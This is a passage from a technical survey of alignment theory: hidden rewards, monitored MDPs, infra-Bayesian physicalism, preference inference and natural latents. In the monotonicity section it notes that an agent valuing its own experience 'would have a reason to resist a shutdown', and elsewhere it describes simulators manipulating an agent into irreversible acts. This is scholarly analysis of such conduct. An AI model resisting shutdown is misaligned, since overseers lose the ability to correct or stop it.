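2. The agent can learn to earn the reward in a broad class of refinements, in which every state can be reached from every other and an agent that knows the model can compute the best policy efficiently.
3. The reward is not just a function of the actions and observations so far.

It is easy to satisfy two of these at a time. The following versions of the room are not from the literature, but they show where the conditions conflict:

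| Ontology | Reward of 1 for | Undogmatic | Learnable | Goes beyond the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four rules above | warm | no | yes | yes |
| The same states without rules | warm | yes | no | yes |
| The same states without rules | light on | yes | yes | no |

Under the four rules, the agent can heat the room, wait long enough to be sure of the temperature, and start again if the room is cold. Once it is confident that the room is warm, it waits forever. A patient agent can test the temperature for as long as it likes, so its average reward can come as close to 1 as it wants.

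This strategy fails without any rules. In one refinement, heating always makes the room warm and waiting always makes it cold, and in another the effects are reversed. If the light flickers at random in both, the situation is the same as in Kosoy's example with the blank observation, and the agent loses 1/2 per step on average. Rewarding the light itself avoids the problem, but that is an ordinary observable reward.

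Kosoy proves that all three conditions can hold at once with an ontology whose states are all the instrumental states. The starting state is completely uncertain, and the reward is any instrumental reward. This ontology can't rule anything out, because every environment is one of its states. But it is little help to the designer, who must again write a reward on predictions, and it has infinitely many states.

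When she published the survey, Kosoy didn't know whether a finite ontology could do the same. A note added later reports a way to construct many examples, including finite ones. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she says that Gergely Szűcs was developing the theory from that starting point and had found "interesting combinatorial objects" beyond it.

We can check a small finite example by hand, again one that is not from the literature. We keep the four states of the room, but "warm" now means that the light will certainly come on if the agent waits next, and "cold" means that it will certainly stay off. We restrict nothing else, including what heating does or whether the room stays warm. This ontology admits every observable environment. If an environment would turn the light on after waiting with probability 0.3, the refinement makes the current state "warm" with probability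 0.3. It then draws a new state in the same way after each action.

The reward for "warm" depends on what would happen if the agent waited, so the history doesn't determine it. On average, it equals the probability that the light would come on after waiting, which is an instrumental reward. Every policy has the same expected total under both rewards, so the hidden reward is learnable wherever the instrumental reward is. Kosoy's theorem guarantees learnability for environments with finitely many visible states and no traps.

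But "warm" no longer means what the designer meant by it. A light that is stuck on makes the room "warm" by definition. The three conditions concern observations and learning, and don't ensure that "warm" keeps the designer's meaning.

Adding more detail to the states can also make the reward unlearnable. Suppose each state records whether the light would come on after waiting and whether it would come on after heating, and the designer rewards states in which the two responses differ. This ontology is undogmatic too. In two possible refinements, the light comes on half the time whatever the agent does. In one, heating leads to states with different responses and waiting leads to states with equal ones. The other reverses these effects. The agent can try only one action at a time, so it never learns which refinement is true.

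### When a hidden reward is also semi-instrumental

If learnability fails, Kosoy hopes that an agent could at least compute the best policy for its prior. This is intractable in general when there are traps, but she suggests it may be tractable in the class of refinements above, even where learning is impossible.

A more direct way to obtain guarantees is to find the hidden rewards that have a semi-instrumental match, as Kosoy's restated question asks. In symbols, a semi-instrumental reward R matches a hidden reward r if

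R(h, I(μ|h)) = r(h)

for every hidden environment μ over the ontology and every history h that can occur in it. Here h is a history of ontology states and actions, and R sees only the actions and observations in it. I(μ|h) is the instrumental state that follows.

A condition for when a hidden reward has a match would connect the two frameworks. A designer could write a reward on familiar states, check that it meets the condition, and then rely on Kosoy's learning guarantee for semi-instrumental rewards.

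The room example suggests what such a condition might look like. If the ontology fixes the light's accuracy after waiting at exactly 90% and leaves everything else open, the instrumental reward 1.25 × P(light on after waiting) − 0.125 is 1 for "warm" and 0 for "cold" in every refinement. A match exists because the designer has specified this one experiment exactly.

Under the original rule, which only requires an accuracy of at least 80%, no match exists. A warm room that stays warm and whose light is on 90% of the time needs a reward of 1. Mixing in a very small chance that the light behaves as it would in some cold room for the next n steps barely changes the probabilities, so the mixture still fits the description of a warm room and needs the same reward. Since R is affine, the mixed-in behaviour must also have a reward of 1. This holds for every n, so by continuity cold rooms that stay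 cold forever must have a reward of 1, but they were supposed to have a reward of 0. Letting R depend on the observed history doesn't help, because a warm room and a cold one can produce the same history.

As we saw, an agent can still learn to keep this room warm, so a semi-instrumental match is sufficient but not necessary for learnability. The equation may be too strict in requiring an exact match. If the agent waits 21 times and takes a majority vote, the result is wrong at most 0.1% of the time in any refinement of the room. The instrumental reward based on that vote is therefore within 0.001 of the hidden reward everywhere, and a vote over more waits comes closer. A theorem about approximate matches would probably be more useful to a designer than one about exact matches.

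### How fast an agent can learn a reward it doesn't see

Kosoy proposes building a theory of hidden rewards on partial monitoring, which studies the same problem without states. In each round, the agent chooses an action and suffers a loss that it doesn't see. It sees only a signal, which may or may not give information about the loss. Partial monitoring theory classifies games with finitely many actions and outcomes by how their worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds n. Regret is the agent's extra loss compared with the best single action in hindsight.

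A mail filter can illustrate all the classes. The filter labels each message as spam or genuine and gets no feedback on whether the label was right. Each mistake reduces the reward by 1. The filter can also prompt the user for the correct label, which reduces the reward by c.

| Cost of asking | Growth of total regret | Growth per message | Per message at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 |
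| above 0, up to 1/2 | √n | 1/√n | 0.001 |
| above 1/2 | n^(2/3) | 1/n^(1/3) | 0.01 |
| asking is impossible | n | constant | does not shrink |

(The last column leaves out constant factors.)

The change at 1/2 occurs because a random guess has an average loss of 1/2. If the loss from asking is smaller than that, asking is a sensible choice for some mixtures of messages, so the filter learns while it plays well. If the loss is larger, the filter asks only to gain information. After m such questions, the total loss from asking is proportional to m, and the filter's error in estimating the proportion of spam is about 1/√m. Over n rounds, this error causes a loss of about n/√m. The two losses balance when m is about n^(2/3).

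The cube root in Kosoy's theorem comes from the same balance, with roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps in place of n messages. Her agent that opens a shutter to count paperclips is like the filter with expensive questions, and her example with the blank observation belongs in the last row. Partial monitoring does not include a world that changes with the agent's actions, where asking a question now can affect what the agent can do or learn later.

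Krueger and others (2016) brought the cost of feedback into reinforcement learning. Their agent earns a reward at every step but must pay to see it. Suppose one of two actions always gives 1 and the other always gives 0. Over 100 steps, an agent that never pays can expect a total of 50. An agent that pays 5 to see its first reward can expect 94.5, because it knows the right action from then on. Kosoy compares this setting with her own, where the agent can't pay to see the reward and must measure it through an experiment that may take many steps.

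Monitored Markov decision processes generalise the setting where the agent takes a penalty to observe a reward. The monitor has its own state, and the agent acts on both the monitor and the environment. The monitor then returns either a number in place of the reward or a blank. Unlike in a POMDP, the agent sees the environment's state, and only the reward may be missing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* argues that the agent should learn how the monitor works, so that it can plan which rewards to observe and visit the states where it is more likely to see them.

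A standard approach to exploration can fail when the agent doesn't always see its rewards. In this approach, the agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried is as good as possible, and lowers its estimate if it sees a smaller reward. *Beyond Optimism* gives an example with a small coin, a large coin farther away and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible. The agent assumes that both coins have the highest possible value, so it takes the nearer one. While the rewards are hidden, it sees nothing that would lower its estimate, so it keeps taking the small coin.

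More feedback doesn't necessarily help. In a variant of the example, every empty tile gives a visible penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin. These penalties could guide the agent to the large coin, but the optimistic agent still takes the small coin because doing so ends the penalties sooner.

An agent can use the rewards it has seen to estimate the ones it doesn't see. An early method kept a table of estimated rewards for each situation and used it whenever the monitor returned a blank. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* replaces the table, which is impractical in large environments, with function approximation, such as a neural network. The network can also estimate rewards in states where the monitor never works, but these estimates depend on the assumption that those states resemble ones where it does. This again extends a reward from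 a few known points, and the choice of network determines how, as simplicity or distance did for the foam box.

Both kinds of estimate also depend on the states of one model. If the agent adopts new states, the table has no entries for them, and the network may have no suitable input. A hidden reward can avoid this problem if the designer's ontology contains the monitor. Suppose the ontology's states record the current reward, and one of its rules is that pressing the button displays that reward correctly. A later model may describe everything else differently, but it must map back to states in which the button works this way. The hidden reward then has a simple instrumental match, which is the average number the agent would see if it pressed the button now. This match is lost if the designer allows pressing the button to change the reward, because the display no longer shows what the reward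 would have been if the agent had not pressed the button.

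## Placing value on computations instead of physical states

A hidden reward needs a map from every new model back to the designer's ontology. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) removes this need by having the agent assign value to the programs that the universe runs instead of to physical states. These programs include the workings of a brain as well as software. The agent's hypotheses can have completely different physical states, such as atoms in one and quantum fields in another, but they all refer to the same programs. The designer therefore has to define the goal only once, as a loss function that the agent tries to minimize.

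### Why not map physics to familiar objects?

Kosoy and Appel first consider giving each hypothesis a function that maps its own physical states Φ directly to a fixed set Φ₀ of things the designer cares about, such as arrangements of paperclips. They reject this because the function is a "bridge rule", an addition to the laws of physics that connects those laws to someone's preferred terms. A rule for finding paperclips among quantum fields is long even if the laws are short, and an agent that favors simple hypotheses can exploit the rule's length in strange ways.

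One problem is that including the map in a hypothesis makes absurd exceptions to the laws of physics far too probable. Suppose the map takes 1,000 bits to write down. Once a hypothesis includes it, the hypothesis can refer to paperclips without defining them again, so the clause "if all the paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles" might add only 20 bits. A simplicity prior then makes the exception only about a million times less likely than ordinary physics. Without the map, the clause would have to describe paperclips in terms of quantum fields, which would take about 1,020 bits. AIXI has the same problem with its camera, since it can express "all pixels are black" in a short phrase, while describing the same condition in terms of physics would take a very long one.

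The other problem is manipulation. An intelligent being in some hypothetical universe could simulate our world and store the positions of our paperclips in a form that a very short map can decode. The agent would then think it more likely that it lives in the simulation, and the being could make the simulation depart from reality when doing so would lead the agent to do something irreversible. Kosoy and Appel think such attacks are still possible against their own agent, but that the simulation hypothesis would lack this large advantage in simplicity.

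Both objections also seem to apply to hidden rewards, because each hypothesis in that approach includes a map λ to the designer's states. Even so, Kosoy has continued to work on both approaches.

### What all the hypotheses share

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. A *computational universe* y assigns an output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four members. At most one of them is mathematically correct, but the agent may not know which.

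A hypothesis consists of its own set of physical states Φ and a joint belief Θ about the computational universe y and the physical state x. Under one hypothesis, for example, the number on a calculator's display equals the output of a certain program. Θ is a set of probability assignments, like the credal sets of hidden rewards, except that the probabilities in each assignment may add up to less than 1. If an assignment is in Θ, so is every smaller one.

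Kosoy and Appel use a subset α of Γ to record which programs the universe runs. α contains the computational universes compatible with everything that has physically happened. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which revises the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every member of α gives 63, the universe has carried out the multiplication. If some members give 16 and others 42, nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

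The loss function L(y, α) depends on which programs run and what they output, so it has the same domain under every hypothesis. The domain doesn't include actions or observations, so two agents with different sensors can have the same loss function, which isn't possible with instrumental rewards.

### The bridge transform

An agent still has to work out which programs are running according to a physical hypothesis. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy's informal criterion is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

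The bridge transform makes this precise. It turns the belief Θ about pairs (y, x) into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). An assignment θ of probabilities to triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. Every triple with positive probability has y in α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace y with s(y) in every triple. Delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

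In symbols, the second condition is

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ,

where (s × id)∗ replaces the outputs, χ deletes the triples that no longer fit, and pr drops α. The condition expresses the idea that if physics doesn't depend on an output, one can change the output and still have something the hypothesis allows.

Suppose there is one program, with output 0 or 1, and there are two physical states, A and B. The hypothesis leaves the output completely open, but says how likely each state is for each output:

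| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the universe doesn't run the program, both outputs are compatible with what happened, so α = {0, 1}. Suppose the output is 0, and θ gives probability 0.5 to state A with α = {0, 1}. Changing the output to 1 doesn't delete this triple, because 1 is in α. But the hypothesis allows A a probability of at most 0.4 when the output is 1, so θ fails the second condition. θ can give at most 0.4 to A with α = {0, 1} and at most 0.1 to B. The remaining 0.5 goes to A with α = {0}, and it disappears when the output changes, so it doesn't violate the condition.

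The chance that the universe doesn't run the program is therefore at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, this bound is always 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event). The bound is 1 if the distributions are the same and 0 if they have no state in common, in which case the program certainly runs.

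We can picture the example as a fair coin flip. On heads, the program does not run, and the outcome is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. On tails, the program runs, and the outcome is A if it outputs 0 and B if it outputs 1. This reproduces the table exactly. But the program might also run every time, with its output ignored half the time, so 0.5 is only an upper bound.

The method works only if the hypothesis leaves outputs open. If the agent were certain that the output was 0, changing it to 1 would always give something the hypothesis rules out, so the transform would count the program as running whatever the physical world is like. In Kosoy's example, the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 would always be yes. An ordinary probability distribution over outputs leads to much the same result, so the theory needs sets of distributions.

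An agent with several hypotheses applies the transform to each one, drops the physical states, and then averages the results using its prior. Averaging the hypotheses first can destroy information. Suppose a physical bit copies a program's output under one hypothesis and shows the opposite under another. The program runs in both cases, but in an even mixture of the two, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the output, so the program may seem not to run.

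The agent then compares policies by their expected loss. For each policy, it keeps only the possibilities in which its own program follows that policy and takes the highest expected loss that the remaining assignments allow.

### What happens when a model becomes more detailed

Suppose a closer look at state A reveals two versions of it, A₁ and A₂. If output 0 always leads to A₁ and output 1 always leads to A₂, the distributions overlap only in B, so the bound on the chance that the program doesn't run falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If instead a coin flip unrelated to the program determines whether A₁ or A₂ occurs, the bound remains 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5.

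Kosoy and Appel prove general versions of both results. Let t map the states of the detailed model to those of the coarser one, and let Θ be the detailed hypothesis. Then

(id × t)∗ Br(Θ) ⊆ Br((id × t)∗ Θ).

The detailed model, translated back, allows nothing that the coarser model ruled out. It may reveal additional programs, but any program that must run according to the coarser model must still run. For any fixed policy, the worst-case expected loss cannot rise. If the extra detail depends on programs only through the coarser state, as with the unrelated coin flip, the agent's beliefs about programs don't change.

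### Carrying a loss over from one ontology

A designer who starts with familiar states needs a way to turn a loss on those states into a loss L(y, α). Kosoy and Appel give a construction with these ingredients:

- a set of states S
- a program T that computes the next state from the present state, the agent's action and "nature's action", which stands for anything the theory leaves open
- an observation rule E, which gives the observation for each state
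- a loss L for every complete history, up to a fixed last step.

The construction then evaluates a pair (y, α) as follows.

1. List the possible histories of states, actions, nature's actions and observations, including histories that stop early.
2. Keep a history only if the universe runs the agent's own program on every sequence of observations along the way, and the program produces the listed actions.
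3. Of these, keep only the histories in which each observation is the one that E gives for the state.
4. Of these, keep only the histories in which T computes each new state from the one before. Every member of α must agree on T's output, so the universe must actually run T on these inputs.
5. For each remaining history, find the complete continuation with the highest loss.
6. Return the lowest of these losses.

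If Z is the set of histories that remain after step 4, the formula is

L_phys(y, α) = min over h in Z of (max over complete g that extend h of L(g)).

The bridge transform lets the agent find itself in step 2. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares the case where its program responds to a red room by lifting the left hand with the case where the program responds by lifting the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs the program with a red room as input, and the agent should expect to see one.

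To illustrate the whole construction, consider a simplified room in which heating always works and nature determines whether waiting lets the room cool. The loss is the number of cold steps out of three. Suppose the universe runs T and the agent's program along two histories. In the first, the room is warm for two steps, and then something destroys the agent and the room. In the worst continuation the third step is cold, so the loss is 1. In the second, which might take place in a simulation, the room is cold for two steps and warm for the third, so the loss is 2. The construction returns 1.

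Taking the lowest loss means only the best history counts. Kosoy says a sum over programs would also be possible, and that the minimum merely seemed less extreme.

Kosoy and Appel test a simpler version of the construction, for a loss defined only on the agent's actions and observations. They translate ordinary environments, in which the agent interacts with the world only through its actions and observations, into physical hypotheses. They prove that this translation doesn't change any policy's expected loss. The result doesn't extend to environments that simulate the agent in situations it never actually faces, because the simulated experiences count as real ones. They prove no comparable theorem for losses on hidden states.

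### Gliders in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbors. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Kosoy and Appel ask how an agent could value gliders when its universe is not such a grid.

For each number of steps t, the construction uses a program that takes the states of all cells that could affect a given cell and returns the state of that cell t steps later. The program needs 9 cells for one step, 25 for two and 40,401 for a hundred. A patch of the grid's history counts as real if it includes the whole past of each of its cells and the universe has computed each cell from that past. As before, the construction fills in the rest of the grid in the worst way and then chooses the best patch.

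Suppose the loss is minus the largest number of gliders that any simulated grid has at step 100 in a square window 50 cells wide. This example is not from the literature. If one computer has simulated a grid with three gliders in the window at that step, and another has simulated a grid with five, the loss is −5, whether the computers are made of atoms or something else. If the second computer had stopped at step 60, the loss would be −3.

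The loss should count gliders only in a small window. If it counted them anywhere on the grid, simulating one glider would be enough for any number of them. The programs take the contents of cells and not their locations, so the same computations also establish a grid with a thousand identical gliders, as long as they are far enough apart. In the small window, all cells depend on overlapping regions of the starting grid, so the universe has to compute the gliders together. The designer also shouldn't count gliders at the first step, because the starting cells need no computation and the construction would choose the best ones.

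### Diamonds and unreliable heaters

The same method is supposed to work for an agent that values diamonds. The designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition and writes a program that simulates this theory. A universe then contains diamonds to the extent that it runs the simulation on histories with diamonds in them. The theory could be classical physics, with diamond defined by its hardness and chemistry, or non-relativistic quantum mechanics, with diamond defined by its molecular structure. These definitions may agree in our universe and differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel see no single right choice. (Training an agent to identify diamonds in a model it has learned is a separate problem.)

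On this view, a real diamond is worth no more than a perfect simulation of one. Kosoy accepts this and suggests that some people may find it liberating, because it no longer matters whether we live in a simulation. But someone who wants physical diamonds, such as a jeweler, would surely disagree. The designer can't fix this by valuing only diamonds in a universe that really obeys quantum mechanics, since the loss function can't distinguish such a universe from a classical one that simulates it.

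Part of the translation problem also remains. A lump of carbon counts as a diamond only if the hypothesis connects its atoms to the output of the designer's program. If the hypothesis describes quantum fields that don't depend on the program's output, the program may not be running, and the agent, which assumes the worst case, gives the lump no value. When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify these connections, Kosoy answered that the prior should include all sorts of them, which the evidence would then narrow down. This is plausible for a program whose output appears on a screen, but less clear for a classical simulation that only approximates what the atoms do, and Kosoy and Appel give only a rough outline of that case.

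They also say they don't know what to do if the designer's theory is stochastic. This excludes even the original room, in which heating works with probability 0.8. One could treat chance as nature's action, with nature picking a number from 1 to 10 and heating working if the number is 8 or lower, but then the probability of 0.8 would have no effect on the loss. The construction accepts a history with any sequence of numbers, regardless of how often that sequence comes up. If the universe runs the program on one lucky sequence and many unlucky ones, only the lucky one counts.

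This gap still seems to be open in 2026. Kosoy and Appel's later notes on their list of open problems report progress on infinite sets of programs, quantum physics and other items, but not on stochastic ontologies. The 2025 revision doesn't address them either. The progress on quantum physics, in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, concerns the physical side of a hypothesis. In Kosoy's outline, the universe measures every observable quantity with the usual quantum probabilities, and the hypothesis leaves the correlations between them unspecified. This helps an agent describe a quantum world, but doesn't give designers a way to write a loss in terms of chance events.

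### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. In the example with states A and B, the chance that the program runs is anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Even if the two rows of the table were identical, the program might still be running, because a more detailed model could always reveal traces of it. Kosoy says that, as far as the agent knows, there could be things smaller than quantum fields that encode large numbers of suffering people.

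The agent prepares for the worst case, so this affects what it can want. Suppose it wants the program to run and has a loss of 1 if the program doesn't. The worst-case expected loss is 0.5, and the agent can lower it by making the physical world depend more strongly on the program's output. If the agent instead wants the program not to run and has a loss of 1 if it does, the worst-case expected loss is 1 whatever the agent does.

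A preference against running a program therefore has no effect on the agent's choices. Kosoy and Appel prove that for any loss function, there is another that gives the same expected losses and never increases when more programs run. They call the requirement that a loss function have this second property the *monotonicity principle*.

Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that has only two possible experiences, a red room and a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome, and having both must be the best or tied for best. The agent may prefer red to green, but it can't dislike either.

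If an agent cares only about its own experiences, extra copies of itself can never make things worse for it, and death is the worst thing that can happen to it, so it would have a reason to resist a shutdown. If an agent cares about other things, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything that matters to it, and creating another world unconnected to ours can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. People's preferences seem different, since most of us can imagine a world that would be better off not existing.

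Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- The principle is correct for perfect physicalists, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make us so, and we may need a separate theory of agents that regard their own point of view as special.
- The formalism is wrong. One could keep only the possibilities in which as few programs as possible run, but this would break the results about refinement and probably harm learning.
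- Nobody can be certain what follows death, because it happens only once. An agent that leaves some probability for an afterlife won't rank death as the very worst outcome. A person who seems to prefer death to suffering may simply have a prior that gives more weight to an afterlife.
- We should accept the odd consequences.

The third response changes the agent's beliefs to preserve its values. It also seems to make the preference to avoid suffering depend on a factual question that most people would consider irrelevant to that preference.

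Kosoy and Appel also ask how much harm the principle would do in practice if an AI learned a user's loss function and converted it with the construction above. The AI would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something even worse, but they argue that things must already have gone badly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create several separate worlds and consider only the best one. For example, an AI that serves both Alice and Bob might make a world for each and overlook atrocities against Bob in Alice's world. Kosoy and Appel think the result would usually be close to what the user wants, but they call for a more careful analysis.

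About a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of then required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", but the theory was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a solution that Kosoy had since devised, which develops the second response. A "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which as few programs as possible run, then adds the others needed to ensure that changing the outputs still gives an allowed possibility. In effect, it assumes that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis requires it to. In the example with A and B, the worst-case loss is now 0.5 whether or not the agent wants the program to run. Agents can therefore dislike programs, and the monotonicity principle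 no longer applies.

This approach has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel predicted. Suppose a hypothesis has a single physical state and leaves a program's output open. Under the conservative transform, the program counts as not running. If the agent then narrows the hypothesis to a definite output, the program counts as running, although nothing physical has changed. Making the states more detailed can have a similar effect. If a state A splits into A₁ and A₂, each tied to one output, the expected loss of an agent that dislikes the program rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A designer who evaluated the coarser model can therefore no longer be sure that refining it won't raise the expected loss.

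This seems a reasonable price, since people also change their view of a situation when they discover suffering in it. But Kosoy still thinks the principle reflects a real limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but can never confidently learn that it isn't. The 2025 revision calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining hole, and proving regret bounds for physicalist agents is its main goal. For now, the approach supplies losses that apply under every hypothesis without a guarantee that an agent can learn to keep them low. (Kosoy has also renamed the theory "formal computational realism", which she considers closer to the terms used in academic philosophy.)

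### Inferring preferences from physical structures

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) also starts from a world without built-in agents, but takes the values from the world itself. Its worlds are generalized cellular automata, in which each cell has a finite number of possible states and a deterministic rule updates all the cells. Any pattern on a finite set of cells is a "structure", including a person, a stone or half of each.

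To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld treats each utility function u on the history of the world as a hypothesis about its purpose and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) P(u) / P(structure).

P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent would choose this structure to maximize the utility function u. P(u) could be a simplicity prior. Entropy increases around almost any structure, so an increase in entropy is weak evidence that a particular structure's utility function favors it. A stone should mostly match constant utility functions, which have no effect on any decision. The welfare of a structure is the average of all the utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. The value of a history is the total welfare of all structures at all times.

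This method gives a value to the histories of any such world without a map to an older model, and a structure can prefer that some program not run. However, it doesn't carry a designer's goal over to a new ontology. It computes the values again for each model, and two models of the same world may give different values. For example, 10 cells have 1,023 non-empty subsets that could hold a structure, but if a more detailed model divides each cell in two, there are 1,048,575. Oesterheld offers no counterpart to the theorems about refinement that would relate the two models' totals. The sums may also diverge or depend on the order of their terms, and doubling one individual's utility function gives that individual more influence. He leaves this last problem open, along with the choice of priors. He expects no problems in extending the method to non-deterministic worlds, since his utility functions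 apply to whole histories and don't require the world to run any particular program.

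## Placing value on concepts that different models share

People usually describe what they value in terms of other people, trees and warm rooms, rather than programs or patterns of cells. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that these are latent variables, quantities that a person infers from the senses using a model of the world. A reward defined on them has a value only inside that model. An AI with a different model has to work out what these variables correspond to in its own, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem.

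The correspondence matters because people care about the quantities themselves and not just their own estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be happy, even though they will never hear news of the friend. Wentworth imagines an AI that ignores this difference and asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank worlds low when they notice mass graves, which they see mostly in pictures of news reports, so the AI concludes that they prefer mass killings to stay out of the news.

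Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead has other problems. People can't foresee all of an action's effects, and some actions may not fit into their model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Some quantities that people value may also correspond to nothing in the AI's model. If a person wants ghosts to be happy but the AI's model has no ghosts, the AI has nothing to improve. Trees are an easier case because examining one tree helps anyone predict what other trees are like, so any good model should have some counterpart for "tree".

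### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell later looked for exact conditions under which a latent variable has such a counterpart. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they compare two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observable quantities but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

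They split the observables into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and define two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so anything that one part reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any moderately large region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant regions are independent of each other. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent that has to hold a region at a set temperature, because its classical and quantum models can predict the same readings on two thermometers even though they describe the gas very differently.

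The main theorem is that if Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant, Bob's determines Alice's. X₁ and X₂ each contain the value of Alice's variable, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that value too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse for the case where Alice's variable mediates. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given either one. Alice's variable is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone only if it is redundant.

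Real quantities seldom meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. It measures errors by conditional entropy. H(Λ|X) is the average number of bits that someone who knows X still needs to specify Λ. It is 0 if X determines Λ, and 1 if Λ remains a fair coin flip. The approximate theorem is

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here ε_med is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's variable, and ε_red is the larger of H(Λ_Alice|X₁) and H(Λ_Alice|X₂). The bound grows with the number of parts when there are more than two, so it usually helps to combine many observations into two large batches.

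### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side comes up more often (the median of the flips). Then she flips it another 1,000 times.

If Bob's variable is the bias, ε_med = 0, because the two batches are independent given the bias. Alice's variable is the majority in the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are almost fair. A batch shows the bias only to within about 0.03, so for these coins the second batch reveals little about which side came up more often in the first, leaving roughly one bit of uncertainty for each coin.

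The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within 0.12 bits. The redundancy error is zero for the first batch, so counting the two errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

Neither quantity is an exact natural latent. A thousand flips can't reveal every digit of the bias, so *Approximately deterministic natural latents* treats the bias of a die as natural only "to reasonable precision". The majority is far from mediating between the two batches. After Carol knows which side won the first batch, the batches still share nearly 3 bits of information, because a majority doesn't distinguish a slight bias from a strong one.

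### From a shared concept to a shared reward

Wentworth and Lorell write about translating concepts and do not apply the theorem to rewards. What follows is an inference from it. Suppose a designer writes a reward R on a redundant variable Λ_A, and a new model with the same predictions has a mediating variable Λ_B. By the theorem, Λ_A = f(Λ_B) for some function f. The reward in the new model is therefore

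R_new(Λ_B) = R(f(Λ_B)).

The designer's variable doesn't need to mediate for the reward to carry over to another model. For example, a reward for coins that land mostly heads would carry over, even though the majority isn't a natural latent.

For a fixed sequence of actions, the present state of a POMDP also mediates between past observations (X₁) and future ones (X₂), because of the Markov property. So if a quantity can be determined from either the past or the future observations alone, every POMDP that makes the same predictions assigns it a value in each state that can occur. An agent could also measure the quantity by acting and observing what follows. If this takes a limited number of steps, a reward based on the quantity is one of Kosoy's instrumental rewards, and so it is consistent under mixtures.

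In the approximate case, the new model's variable allows only a best guess at the designer's variable. The probability that this guess is wrong is at most half the remaining entropy, in bits. In the original room, for example, the light is right 90% of the time. Suppose warm and cold are equally likely at the start. The agent waits, and its observations of the light form two equal batches.

| Looks per batch | Uncertainty about "warm" after one batch | Bound for any mediating model | Largest chance of a wrong guess |
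|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits | 47% |
| 5 | 0.043 bits | 0.086 bits | 4.3% |

A reward between 0 and 1 carries over with an average error of at most 0.043 when each batch contains five observations, but with single observations the guaranteed limit on the error is hardly better than that of a blind guess.

A guaranteed translation may still miss what the designer meant. Suppose the owner of an old house believes that a ghost makes the pipes knock and the lamps flicker exactly when it is unhappy. An engineer attributes both signs to a faulty pump, which causes them whenever it runs. The two models make the same predictions, and "the ghost is unhappy" translates perfectly into "the pump is running". An AI designed to make the ghost happy would therefore switch off the pump. The owner might be grateful for the quiet, but what the owner valued was the ghost's happiness.

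### Better predictions and stronger optimization

The requirement that both models make the same predictions is a serious limitation. An agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts something better. The theorem then applies only to observables on which the two models' predictions still agree.

If a box is either full or empty, pressing it and shaking it are redundant ways of finding out which. But the foam box makes a sound only when pressed, so the two readings disagree, and the theorem gives no more reason to prefer one of them than an affine extension does. A light that is stuck on causes a different failure, because both batches of looks indicate that the room is warm.

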